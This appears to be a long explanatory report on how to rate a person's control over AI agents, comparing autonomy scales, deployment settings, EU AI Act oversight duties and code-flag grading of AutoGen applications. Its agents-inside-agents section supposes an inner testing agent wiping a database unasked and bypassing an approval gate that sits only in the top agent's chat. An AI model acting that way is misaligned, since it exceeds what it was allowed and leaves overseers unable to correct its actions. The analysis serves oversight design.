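"Consultant" is the most misleading word the scales share. For Morris and colleagues, the consultant is an AI that waits until a person calls on it. Feng and colleagues would probably put that AI at L1, where the user is an operator who directs the work. They use "consultant" for the user at L3, whom the agent asks for advice, and that level is closer to Morris and colleagues' "expert" level. So a customer who buys a "consultant-level" agent might expect to run the whole job, or to answer an occasional question while the agent runs it.

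"Collaborator" is less confusing, since people and AI share the work whether the term describes the person or the AI. However, it is level 3 for Morris and colleagues and L2 for Feng and colleagues. Morris and colleagues use "agent" more narrowly than others do, only for the fully autonomous level. On their scale, an invoice agent that asks permission before large payments would be an "expert", not an "agent".

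"Operator" has even more meanings. Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, uses it for the person at the controls, even at Sheridan and Verplank's level 10, where the computer ignores that person. Feng and colleagues use it only for a user who is in charge of the work, while Tomsett and colleagues use it for whoever gives the system inputs. It is also the name of a product and a legal category in the EU AI Act. A contract that makes "the operator" responsible for checking payments could therefore be referring to the bookkeeper, the clerk or the software company.

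The observer can be either the user or the agent, depending on the taxonomy. Feng and colleagues use "observer" for a user who watches the agent and has very little control over it, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "observation only" for an agent that can watch its environment but not change it.

### One agent on four scales

Suppose the bookkeeper is an approver. The agent pays known suppliers up to 1,000 dollars and notifies the bookkeeper afterwards. It holds larger payments, and any payment to a new account, until the bookkeeper consents. The company then changes one setting so that the agent sends the held payments after ten minutes unless the bookkeeper objects.

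| Scale | What varies | Level when the bookkeeper must approve | Level when the bookkeeper can only object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who chooses, whether the person can prevent the action, and what the person is told | 5 for held payments, 7 for the rest | 6 for delayed payments, 7 for the rest |
| Morris and colleagues | The AI's role | 4 (expert) | 4 (expert) |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | How much the AI does unaided | A.3 or A.4 | A.4 |
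| Feng and colleagues | What the user can do | L4 (approver) | No exact match |

Three of the scales can give this agent a 4, but the numbers aren't comparable. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the first version is A.3 if large payments count as critical decisions that need the bookkeeper's input, and A.4 if small payments to known suppliers count as the circumstances in which the agent can work alone. Both descriptions are accurate, so two careful assessors could disagree.

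The new setting makes a practical difference, because a fraudulent invoice that arrives during lunch now gets paid. Sheridan and Verplank's scale puts the two versions at separate levels. Morris and colleagues' scale puts them at the same level, since the AI leads the work in both. Feng and colleagues' scale has no obvious place for the second version, because the bookkeeper can stop one payment without shutting down the agent, which their observer can't do, but the agent no longer needs anyone's approval.

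The older scale also has gaps. None of its ten levels describes a bookkeeper and an agent editing the same plan and working in parallel, as they do in Feng and colleagues' collaborator role. The five roles suit a longer piece of work, while the older scale suits a single decision that a computer proposes or makes, so an assessor mainly interested in payments would learn more from the ten levels.

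### What a single scale hides

Human-factors researchers argued about levels of autonomy for years before anyone applied them to today's AI agents. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a US Defense Science Board task force reviewed many studies of these levels funded by the Department of Defense. It concluded that they were "not particularly helpful" for designing autonomous systems, and that they focused attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with people.

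The task force blamed a misreading of Sheridan's work. His levels described how a person and a machine interact at a given moment, but planners had treated them as stages of development, as though a whole vehicle operated at one level and the next should reach a higher one. A drone's mission has many functions, some of them simultaneous, and people and computers can divide each one differently. For example, the drone may take off and follow its route automatically while a person interprets the images. The task force wanted designers to record who does what in each phase of a mission and at each rank, from the pilot to the mission commander.

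Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, add that "autonomy" combines two different properties. Self-sufficiency is a machine's ability to manage without help, and self-directedness is its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. Their engineers let them do less by themselves than they could, because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call the opposite case, in which a machine has more freedom than it can handle, over-trust.

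Feng and colleagues avoid much of this criticism by separating capability from autonomy. They are more open to another objection from Bradshaw and colleagues, that levels describe how people and machines divide up tasks but neglect how they depend on each other. To work with a machine, a person must be able to see what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Suppose one invoice agent asks for approval by showing the amount and a button, and another also shows that the merchant's bank details changed last week. Both are L4 agents with an approver, but only the second gives the bookkeeper a reasonable chance of catching fraud.

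Airlines found the same problem in practice. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* cites a 2013 report for the US aviation regulator, which found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels for cockpit automation. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately, so the airlines concluded that no simple ranking existed. They rewrote their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination suited the situation.

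Jamieson and Skraaning replied to an article by David Kaber, a human-factors researcher, in a 2018 journal issue devoted to the dispute. Kaber had defended levels of automation while admitting that experiments on them gave inconsistent results. He wanted more detailed levels that would help designers predict a person's performance, workload and awareness of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that more detail would help. They found that only four of the 18 experiments combined in an influential analysis had used participants other than students. Those four, together with their own experiment on licensed nuclear plant operators, gave little support to the predicted effects. In the nuclear experiment, more automation did not affect routine performance or workload, and the operators' awareness of the situation improved.

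Five experiments are too few to show that levels never predict anything in complex work, and Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the predictions may hold for simple work. Their evidence also concerns how people perform at each level, so a level could still accurately record whether a payment waits for a bookkeeper even if it poorly predicts whether the bookkeeper will notice a fraud.

### Why people still use levels

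Sheridan himself defended levels only modestly. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote him as saying that they were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He also thought the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles were levels that didn't suit their context. In the 2018 exchange, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarises, he doubted that anyone could make a science of dividing work between people and machines. But *The 4D LINT Model of Function Allocation*, which he co-wrote, calls the levels useful and adds dimensions to them.

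Other contributors to the exchange thought levels were worth keeping if designers used them alongside something else. Wickens (2017) argued in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that researchers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying parts of the model and elaborating others. Kaber (2019) reports in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* that Mica Endsley thought levels were useful but wanted a model that covered more design factors. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* presents the level as one of several choices, along with which function to automate and when.

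Kaber recommends using levels early, when designers are sketching which jobs could go to the person and which to the machine, and then turning to more detailed methods. The five roles seem suited to the same use. A team planning an invoice agent can decide in one meeting that the bookkeeper should be an approver, and then spend much longer on what the approval screen should show.

Levels also help people who write rules. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* points to the driving levels as evidence that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel worry that, without gradations, regulators would apply the same standards to very different agents. But Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the driving standard leaves out active safety systems such as automatic emergency braking, and wonder how well such a simplified scheme can serve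 regulators. A rule for agents that referred only to a level could have similar gaps.

Two of the other replies to Kaber matter more than the general dispute when assessing a person's role. Cummings saw no use for levels beyond classifying systems. That is a serious complaint for a designer, but classification is much of an assessor's work. Naikar objected that levels describe who does what and leave out who can do what. This is a greater problem, because a control role includes powers that a person seldom uses. A bookkeeper who hasn't rejected a payment all year may still be able to reject one, and a record of who did what wouldn't show it.

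An assessor can keep the levels and avoid the worst of these problems by attaching each level to a particular action, as in "level 5 for payments to new accounts and level 7 for small payments to known suppliers". This takes longer to read than "L4", but the company's auditor can see from it which payments somebody had to approve, and it would change if the company replaced the approval with a ten-minute veto.

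## Why can the same agent put people in different roles?

The company replaced the bookkeeper's approval with a ten-minute veto by changing one setting, without changing the agent. Deployers decide much of a person's role this way, after the developer has finished. Their choices make up the deployment context, which is the settings, tools, triggers, task and people around an agent in use.

### What the deployer decides

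Permission settings determine which actions wait for a person's approval. In a report on managing the risks of agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) give developers the task of building the checks that run before an agent uses a tool. Deployers fit the agent's permissions to its surroundings and decide which actions need fresh authorisation. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has no network access by default and can edit files only in its current workspace. Such defaults are easy to change in a hurry, and Huawei's advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, warns deployers not to grant permissions with a single click to save time.

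A person's role also depends on what starts the agent. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to pay an invoice, she knows the work is under way and is probably still at her desk to answer questions. If an incoming email starts the agent at two in the morning, the same approval gate holds the payment for hours, and a deployer who dislikes the delay may remove the gate. An agent may also keep working after the session in which a user authorised it. Bengio and colleagues want organisations to decide in advance whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer or need renewing.

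An approval gate on payments has no effect until the deployer connects a payment tool. Feng and colleagues note that a tool for altering a database gives an agent new reasons to seek approval, so adding a tool can give the person more to do. Adding data can have the opposite effect. An invoice agent without access to delivery records has to ask the bookkeeper whether the timber arrived. Once the company connects those records, the agent can look up the delivery and has one less reason to consult the bookkeeper, even though the approval settings haven't changed.

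The task can change a person's role even when the agent's settings stay the same. "Find the order for this invoice" leaves the planning to the bookkeeper, while "deal with this week's invoices" hands it to the agent. The task also affects how much a person can correct afterwards. Zheng and colleagues contrast a coding agent that saves its changes to a repository, where a person can restore the earlier version, with an agent that sends a chemical plant commands that nobody can take back. A reviewer has some control over the first agent's results but very little over the second's.

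The deployer also chooses who fills the role. A temp who covers for the bookkeeper gets the same screen and button, but may not know that the timber merchant has used one bank for twenty years, or may not dare to delay a payment that a director wants made. The temp is still an approver on Feng and colleagues' scale. ExxonMobil's advice-only agent for oil-field engineers also depends on who uses it. Zheng and colleagues say that interpreting its findings often takes engineering judgement and tacit knowledge, so its advice would be much riskier for someone without them. People's habits also change as they use an agent, even if the deployer changes nothing.

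### One coding agent in four deployments

Suppose an online shop sometimes applies a discount twice, and a programmer uses a coding agent to fix the bug. The four deployments below use the same model and orchestration code and differ only in configuration.

| Deployment | What changed | What the programmer can do | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete helper | Typing triggers the agent, which can only suggest code | Write the fix, accept or ignore suggestions | Operator (L1) |
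| Editor with approval gates | The agent can edit files and run commands, but each action waits | Rewrite the plan, alter or reject each edit, take over | Collaborator (L2) |
| Session with approvals off | Edits and commands no longer wait | Interrupt, answer questions, request changes | Consultant (L3) |
| Overnight job | A schedule starts the agent, which has instructions not to ask questions | Read the log in the morning | Observer (L5) |

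As an autocomplete helper, the agent suggests the next few lines while the programmer types. The programmer still has to find the bug and decide how to fix it. Feng and colleagues place this kind of help at L1.

In the editor, the agent drafts a plan, finds the code that calculates discounts and proposes an edit. The programmer can rewrite the plan and, at each pause, change the proposed code, so "collaborator" fits better than "approver" even though the agent waits for approval. A programmer who only ever clicked "accept" would be hard to distinguish from an approver.

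With approvals switched off, the agent plans, edits and runs its tests without pausing, and the programmer usually sees an edit only after the agent has made it. The agent may still ask which discount should apply when a customer has two codes, because the setting stops only requests for approval. The programmer has moved from in the loop to on the loop, and the work continues when the programmer is away.

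The overnight job keeps approvals off and adds a schedule. Nobody is there to answer questions, so the company also tells the agent to make its best guess about the discount codes. The programmer is now an observer, and a weak one, because someone who is asleep can't use the off switch. If the company had left the approval gates on, the agent would have stopped at its first edit and waited until morning.

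The role also depends on what happens to the finished fix. Many software teams require a person to review a change before it goes into the live product. On such a team, the programmer observes the overnight work but approves its release. The review requirement is part of the team's code repository, so an assessor who read only the agent's code would miss it.

### Agents inside agents

For a larger job, the company might use several agents instead of one. A top agent would talk to the programmer and give parts of the work to other agents, which search the code, write the fix and run the tests. The top agent could consult the programmer about discount codes while the testing agent wipes and rebuilds a database without asking anyone.

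The same can happen with the medical agent that Feng and colleagues place behind a chatbot. If the medical agent asks a question and the chatbot answers it, the person may never learn that the question was asked. The chatbot's level describes only the conversation the person can see, and neither agent's level shows whether the person could have corrected the medical agent.

It seems more practical for an assessor to rate the person's role in each action, as with the invoice payments, than to list the inner agents and rate each one. Bengio and colleagues report that orchestration software increasingly creates agents for one short task, and can clone and destroy them rapidly, so the list may be out of date before anyone finishes it. With roles rated by action, whichever agent carries it out, the programmer might be a consultant on the plan and an approver of the release, with no part in the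 testing.

This approach also shows why where a gate is placed matters. If the database holds every deletion until a person approves it, the gate works for any agent. The testing agent can bypass a gate that exists only in the top agent's chat window.

In ExxonMobil's system for repairing gaps in drilling data, a supervisor agent routes requests to four specialised agents. The software passes the user's identity from the supervisor to the tools, limits how many times the agents can loop, and keeps a record that nobody can alter. Zheng and colleagues rate each inner agent C3 on their C1 to C5 capability scale but rate the whole system C4, because it can find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair in pursuit of one goal. They conclude that capability ratings should cover the combined system. The same seems true of human control, since every part could have a modest rating while the agents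 together carry out a chain of actions that no person sees.

### Levels for a task and a permission

Two frameworks from 2026 make an agent's level depend on how it is deployed. Zheng and colleagues' Allowed Autonomy Level records how much autonomy an organisation permits an agent in a particular use. At A1 the agent does a single task when a person calls on it, and at A2 it only gives advice. At A3 it carries out several steps under supervision. At A4 people set the goals and limits but don't approve individual actions, and at A5 they set only the policies. The informal names for the person's role range from "hands on" at A1 to "mind off" at A5.

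Reviewers start from the highest level the agent's capability allows and move down until the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the agent needs a redesign. ExxonMobil's data-repair system could have run at A4 but runs at A3. Zheng and colleagues justify this level partly by noting that people can check the results independently and reverse the repairs. The oil-field agent could have run at A3, but it runs at A2 because nobody can check its conclusions in the same way.

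Level A3 covers a wide range of human control. An action at A3 may need approval beforehand, or it may go ahead without approval if people can reverse it or otherwise limit the harm. A bookkeeper who approves every payment and one who can only recover bad payments afterwards could both be working with an A3 agent. The level also records what the organisation has authorised, so somebody still has to check that the agent's settings match.

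Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, go further and deny that autonomy is a fixed property of an agent at all. Their metamodel, a template for describing how people and AI agents develop software together, expresses it as a function:

autonomy level = f(task, context, collaboration pattern)

The context includes the phase of the project, the regulations that apply and the organisation's norms. The collaboration pattern covers who coordinates the work and how the team makes decisions, for instance by vote or human approval. The levels run from AL0 to AL4 and depend on whether the agent has authority to carry out a task, break it into parts, start new tasks and reorganise the team. Hasan and colleagues use "start" to mean starting without an external trigger. An invoice agent that begins work whenever an email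 arrives would therefore lack this authority, even though no person asked it to begin.

One example is an existing tool for planning software. The user asks a "product owner" agent for a list of requirements, and that agent collects suggestions from a developer agent and a quality agent before the user approves the draft. The developer and quality agents are at AL1 because they only make suggestions. When the next task is to rank the requirements, both rise to AL2 because their rankings count towards the result. The user goes from approving a draft to choosing the ranking method and voting on the results. The user still has a decisive say, so a higher level for an agent doesn't necessarily mean less control for the person.

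The example can't show how much each factor matters, because the task and the collaboration pattern change together while the context stays the same. Hasan and colleagues leave the details of the function for later work, so two assessors could agree on all three inputs and still choose different levels. Zheng and colleagues have not yet studied how much such judgements vary.

### How EU law divides oversight

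The EU AI Act also divides human oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. These rules cover only high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants but probably not an agent that pays a company's invoices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For a recruitment agent, the provider could write code that holds every rejection until a recruiter approves it, or tell employers to have a recruiter review the rejections.

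In either case, the provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers do their job, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely too much on such systems.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, and suspend its use if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create certain risks. But it can still organise its own staff and resources as it chooses. A provider's manual could therefore describe the recruiter's review in detail while the deployer gives the job to an untrained intern with four hundred rejections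 to check by Friday. That would breach Article 26, but someone assessing only the manual could not detect it.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities don't need the second check where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The same software may therefore need two human checkers at one organisation but not at another.

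None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, sets their start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. Most systems on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

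A weaker duty already applies, and it isn't limited to high-risk systems. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who work with AI, although under the July amendment they need not guarantee any particular level. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, enforcement of this duty began on 2 August 2026. The bookkeeper might therefore get some training, but the duty doesn't give them the power to approve or stop a payment.

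### Which configuration does a rating describe?

Three careful assessors could rate the coding agent L2, L3 and L5 if each looked at a different deployment. An assessor therefore has to say whether a rating describes the default settings, the most permissive settings or the settings somebody actually uses.

Default settings are usually the easiest to find and suit comparisons between products, but they apply only to customers who never change them. The most permissive settings are more useful for judging risk because they show how little control a person might be left with. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates also state a maximum level for a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. A new tool or a different environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply for renewal. But rating an agent by its most permissive settings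 could put it at L5 whenever its deployer can turn off both approvals and questions, even if most customers use it cautiously. An assessor could also give a range of levels, as long as they state which settings produce each end.

Only the actual configuration shows what a particular bookkeeper can do, and it is the evidence that matters when a payment goes wrong. It is also the hardest to obtain, because the deployer holds it and may have changed it since the payment. To show that a fraudulent payment in March needed the bookkeeper's consent, the company needs a record of the approval settings, the connected tools and who was doing the bookkeeper's job on the day of the payment.

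## Can the role be read from an agent's code?

Anyone can read the source code of an open-source agent, whereas a company's past approval settings may be hard to recover. At a 2024 workshop, Cihon and colleagues presented a method for grading an agent's autonomy from its code, and they published the full study in February 2025. They graded ten applications without running any of them. One of the five things they graded was how the software involves a person, so their method should reveal something about that person's role.

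All ten applications used AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building agents. A framework is ready-made orchestration code, so the developer only has to write a few lines specifying the agents, the model each one uses and what each may do. More than 2,300 other projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depended on AutoGen at the time. They all use AutoGen's names for the settings, so an assessor can find many of the settings with a text search.

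### Five attributes and the settings behind them

Cihon and colleagues grade two attributes of an application's impact (actions and environment) and three attributes of its oversight (orchestration, human in the loop, and observability). They grade each attribute Lower, Middle or Higher, where Higher always means more autonomy. For each attribute, they name "code flags", the settings an assessor should look for.

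| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Code flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools chosen in advance | Any action that code can perform | Whether agents may run code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | A Docker container | The internet and the computer it runs on | Whether Docker is on, and whether there is a browser |
| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | Flexible order, with a limit | No limit | Maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
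| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about stopping | Agents never consult the user | `human_input_mode` |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs | Any code for logging or display |

(A Docker container is a closed-off space in which a program can run without directly altering the rest of the computer.)

Every agent in an AutoGen application has its own `human_input_mode`, which takes one of three values, as documented by AG2, a separately maintained version of AutoGen. With ALWAYS, the agent prompts a person every time it receives a message. With TERMINATE, it prompts only when it receives a message that would end the conversation, or when it has sent as many automatic replies in a row as the developer allows. With NEVER, it doesn't prompt anyone. In the scoring scheme, ALWAYS is Lower, TERMINATE is Middle and NEVER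 is Higher. An application whose agents have different values is also Middle.

Some of the other flags only loosely match their grades. An application gets Lower for environment, which is supposed to mean limited internet access, if Docker is on and the developer hasn't set up a browser. But Cihon and colleagues note that a container can reach the internet by default. An application with no limit on automatic replies gets Higher for orchestration, on the reasoning that its agents could reply indefinitely, but AG2's documentation describes a built-in limit that applies when the developer sets none. For actions, an application gets Higher unless its developer has explicitly turned code execution off. An assessor therefore has to know the framework's defaults as well as what the application's code does.

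### What the ten applications scored

Cihon and colleagues chose the five projects with the most GitHub stars among those that depended on AutoGen, and five more that they considered significant. Three researchers graded each project and then reached a consensus. Kappa, in the last column, measures their agreement beyond chance.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
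| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Seven of the ten applications received the highest autonomy grade for human in the loop, meaning that their agents never consult the user. An application's grades can differ across attributes. GPT-Academic got Higher for actions, environment and orchestration but Lower for human in the loop, so it can do almost anything as long as a user is present. Cihon and colleagues don't combine the five grades into one level.

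Two of the seven, AutoGen Studio and Composio, are platforms where people build their own agents with different levels of autonomy. A grade of Higher can't describe every agent built on them, so it has to refer to a particular configuration, such as the one that comes with the platform.

The paper's text and its table of scores disagree about observability. The text says no application was graded Lower, but the table lists five Lower grades and no Higher ones. The text also suggests that open-source developers keep logs because they care about transparency. That would explain why no application was graded Higher, the grade for those without logs, so the table is probably right and the text probably says "Lower" where it should say "Higher".

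Two of the grades for human in the loop don't follow the scoring rule. Cihon and colleagues describe Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which reasons over data, in the same terms. In both, one inner agent needs a person, as a fallback or as the main source of input, while the agents that carry out the work run without a person. Under the rule, both should be graded Middle, but Dream Team got Higher and GraphRAG got Lower. The raters may have had a good reason, perhaps that the person is only a fallback in Dream Team but supplies the main input in GraphRAG. If so, the raters were judging what the person does, which the flag doesn't record.

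Cihon and colleagues also found that developers mostly kept AutoGen's default arrangements for human oversight. They name one exception, Composio, which consistently overrode a default so that its agents ran code outside Docker. A few people at Microsoft may therefore have settled how much oversight many applications have, including those whose developers never thought about it. Cihon and colleagues recommend studying more applications to help set responsible defaults.

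The evidence for the finding is thin, though. The paper gives no count of the settings that developers left alone, and the grades don't obviously support the finding. AutoGen ran code in Docker by default, yet seven applications got Higher for environment, which, judging by the flag, requires someone to have switched Docker off. AutoGen's tutorial gives TERMINATE as the default for its basic type of agent, but only one application got the matching grade of Middle. AutoGen's other types of agent may have had different defaults, which would explain some of the mismatch.

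### How far did the raters agree?

Three people can give the same grade by luck, and this happens more often when one grade is much more common than the others. Kappa allows for luck. The version for three or more raters is Fleiss' kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose three raters grade ten applications. All three agree on seven applications and split two to one on the other three. Each application has three pairs of raters, for a total of 30 pairs. All 21 pairs agree on the first seven applications, and one pair agrees on each of the other three, so 24 of the 30 pairs agree, or 0.80. Suppose also that 18 of the 30 grades were Higher, 6 were Middle and 6 were Lower. The probability that two grades picked at random match is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or 0.64.

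That is also the study's overall kappa, and by the usual convention it counts as "substantial" agreement, which starts just above 0.60. With only ten applications, one more disagreement can change the figure considerably. If the raters in the example had disagreed on one more application, with the same mix of grades, kappa would have fallen to 0.52.

Kappa also falls when nearly everything gets the same grade. If each rater gave 24 Higher grades and 6 Middle, the same proportions as the consensus grades for actions, chance agreement would be 0.68. Two raters who again agreed on 24 of the thirty would then have a kappa of only 0.38. So the low figure for actions, 0.30, exaggerates how much the raters disagreed. Assuming that their individual grades had roughly the same proportions as the consensus, two raters agreed about 78 percent of the time on actions, 84 percent on human in the loop and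 74 percent on observability, which would make observability the hardest attribute to grade.

The overall figure has the opposite problem. It is well above the five attributes' average of 0.54, probably because pooling all fifty grades spreads them more evenly, which lowers the agreement expected by chance. The 0.65 for human in the loop is more relevant to the person's role.

Cihon and colleagues give three reasons for the difficulties. Developers can give agents new actions by writing their own tools or adding a second framework, so AutoGen's settings don't list everything an agent can do. The raters found it hard to judge when logs that help a developer also give a user real awareness of what is happening. An agent in an environment that seems closed may still reach other systems over a network.

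High agreement among raters would not prove that their grades were right. Three raters who each find NEVER in a file will all give the grade Higher, and they could all be wrong about what the person does.

### Scoring a small configuration

The following invented configuration sets up a conversation between a bookkeeper and an invoice agent.

```python
bookkeeper = ConversableAgent(
    "bookkeeper",
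    llm_config=False,
    human_input_mode="ALWAYS",
    code_execution_config={"use_docker": True},
)

invoice_agent = ConversableAgent(
    "invoice_agent",
    llm_config=model_settings,
    system_message="Write code to process the invoices.",
    human_input_mode="NEVER",
    code_execution_config=False,
    max_consecutive_auto_reply=20,
)
```

AutoGen treats both the invoice agent and the bookkeeper's stand-in as agents, but the stand-in has no language model behind it. The invoice agent writes code, for instance to look up a supplier or send a payment, and sends it as a message to the stand-in, which can run it.

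An assessor could score this in a few minutes. Actions are Higher because one of the two agents may run code. Environment is Lower because Docker is on and there is no browser, although the code could still contact the company's bank over the internet. Orchestration is Middle because automatic replies are limited to twenty. Human in the loop is also Middle because one agent is set to ALWAYS and the other to NEVER, which counts as a mixture. Observability is Higher because there is no logging or display code.

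The assessor now has to name the bookkeeper's role. The bookkeeper gets a prompt whenever the invoice agent sends a message. According to AutoGen's tutorial, a person at such a prompt can type a reply, end the conversation, or skip the prompt and let an automatic reply go out. Here, if the bookkeeper skips the prompt, the program runs whatever code has just arrived and sends back the result.

The bookkeeper can have any of four roles under the same agent configuration. The bookkeeper is an operator if they type "find the order for the timber invoice", read the result and then type the next instruction. They are a collaborator if they rewrite the agent's list of invoices and handle two of them personally while the agent does the others. They are a consultant if the agent asks whether the company would rather take the discount or keep its cash, and they answer. They are an approver if the agent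 sends finished code for a payment and they only let it run or stop it.

The flag rules out the observer, one of Feng and colleagues' five roles, as long as somebody is at the keyboard. That person can redirect the agent without shutting it down, and so has more control than an observer. The other four roles remain possible.

### When the person is asked, and about what

AutoGen's `human_input_mode` controls when the software prompts a person, but not what the prompt contains. AutoGen counts messages, while a control role depends on decisions, and the number of messages can be a very poor measure of what a person decides. One message might contain code that pays forty suppliers, and pressing Enter once would approve every payment. In another forty messages, the agent might only ask which folder to open.

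Cihon and colleagues recognize this problem. They ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several ways of finding information is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval after every mouse click. They answer that it may depend on which actions need approval, which a three-step grade can't capture.

The ALWAYS setting also doesn't guarantee that the agent will wait for a person. Cihon and colleagues write that an agent with this setting may carry on after a delay if its developer gave it an automatic reply, and otherwise waits. The bookkeeper would be what Baum and Laux call a switch in the first case and a gate in the second, but both cases get the same rating, Lower.

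TERMINATE covers an even wider range of human involvement. In AutoGen's tutorial, two agents play a game in which one guesses the other's secret number. The agent that knows the number has TERMINATE and a limit of one automatic reply, so the software asks the person to step in after each automatic reply, and the person writes every second answer. With a limit of fifty, the same person might not be asked until the game was over. An invoice agent with TERMINATE would be rated Middle whether it consulted the bookkeeper about every other message or only after making all the payments.

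NEVER is the easiest value to misread, because it applies to one agent and an application can contain several. AG2's guide to involving people pairs an AI agent set to NEVER with a "human" agent set to ALWAYS. AutoGen's tutorial does the same in another round of the guessing game, where a person makes every guess. An assessor who looked only at the AI's setting would conclude that it runs by itself, even though a person is clearly in the loop.

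Code can also suggest more human control than there is. In the nested arrangements described earlier, the agent that talks to the user may be set to ALWAYS while the inner agents that do the work are set to NEVER. Cihon and colleagues warn that checking for a human in the loop can then miss complex and possibly opaque activity behind the conversation.

A person may also be able to stop or change an agent's actions in ways that don't appear in any of these settings. For example, a developer could write a payment tool that asks for confirmation itself, or put the approval button on a web page that then passes the order to the agent. To find such cases, an assessor would have to trace the code backwards from the payment and note every place where a person could stop or change the payment. This would identify human control over payments much more accurately than the flag does, but it would take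 longer and require a good programmer, so code inspection would lose some of the ease that makes it attractive.

### Is code inspection worth doing?

Cihon and colleagues list several other limits of code inspection. It can't show behaviour that appears only in a complicated environment, or how an agent's actions change that environment and affect what it does next. It may also miss an agent's reliance on outside data or a network connection. For example, an invoice agent that normally checks deliveries by itself might ask the bookkeeper about them when the delivery database is down.

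Cihon and colleagues don't grade how specific the agent's goals are, how agents interact with each other or what happens when something fails, because these depend partly on the model and on conditions during use. They add that knowing what the intended users need and can do would help in judging human involvement. Their method can't supply this, because the code is the same whoever receives the prompt.

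Feng and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that code doesn't show how the user and the agent interact. They want evaluators to measure how much involvement an agent asks for to complete a task. Suppose two companies run the configuration above with different models. At the first company, the agent asks the bookkeeper about the timber merchant's discount. At the second, it takes the discount and sends the code for the payment. Only the first company's bookkeeper is a consultant for that decision, although both companies use the same settings.

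This objection seems right about consultants and collaborators, whose roles depend on what the agent brings up. It is weaker for an approver at a fixed checkpoint, because the checkpoint doesn't depend on the model. It is also weak when an agent has no way for a person to respond, since it is then clear without watching the agent run that its user can't be a consultant.

The disagreement is small in practice, because Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary check, and Cihon and colleagues present it as a complement to tests of running systems and suggest comparing the two methods on selected agents. A company with two hundred agents could read the code of all of them, then test only those whose approval gates are unclear.

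How well this works depends on how many agents the first check removes. In the pilot, seven in ten applications got the highest grade for human in the loop. If a company's 200 agents scored similarly, and it tested every agent with that grade, it would still have 140 to test.

### What has happened to AutoGen

The flags belong to one framework, AutoGen, which has since changed a great deal. When several copies of AutoGen were in circulation, Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) explained that the company was maintaining version 0.2 while introducing version 0.4. Microsoft Research (2025) described version 0.4 as a complete redesign. In October 2025 Microsoft introduced a successor, Microsoft Agent Framework, and VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that AutoGen would still get bug fixes and security patches but no new features. AutoGen's project page now describes it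 as community managed and sends new users to the successor. Microsoft released version 1.0 of the Agent Framework on 3 April 2026 and urged AutoGen users to migrate (Microsoft, 2026).

An assessor can still find `human_input_mode` in AG2 and in applications that never upgraded. Elsewhere the search may find nothing, which is hard to interpret. According to Microsoft's migration guide, teams of agents in the redesigned AutoGen had no built-in way to pause for a person, so developers who wanted an approval step had to write their own. Such an application could have a good approval step without containing any of the words on the assessor's list.

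Defaults have changed as well. According to the migration guide, an assistant agent in the redesigned AutoGen stops after one round of tool use unless the developer raises the limit, while an agent in the new framework keeps using tools until it has a final answer. Code that sets no limit therefore gives an agent less autonomy in the redesigned AutoGen than in the new framework, and assessors would have to rewrite their scoring rules for each.

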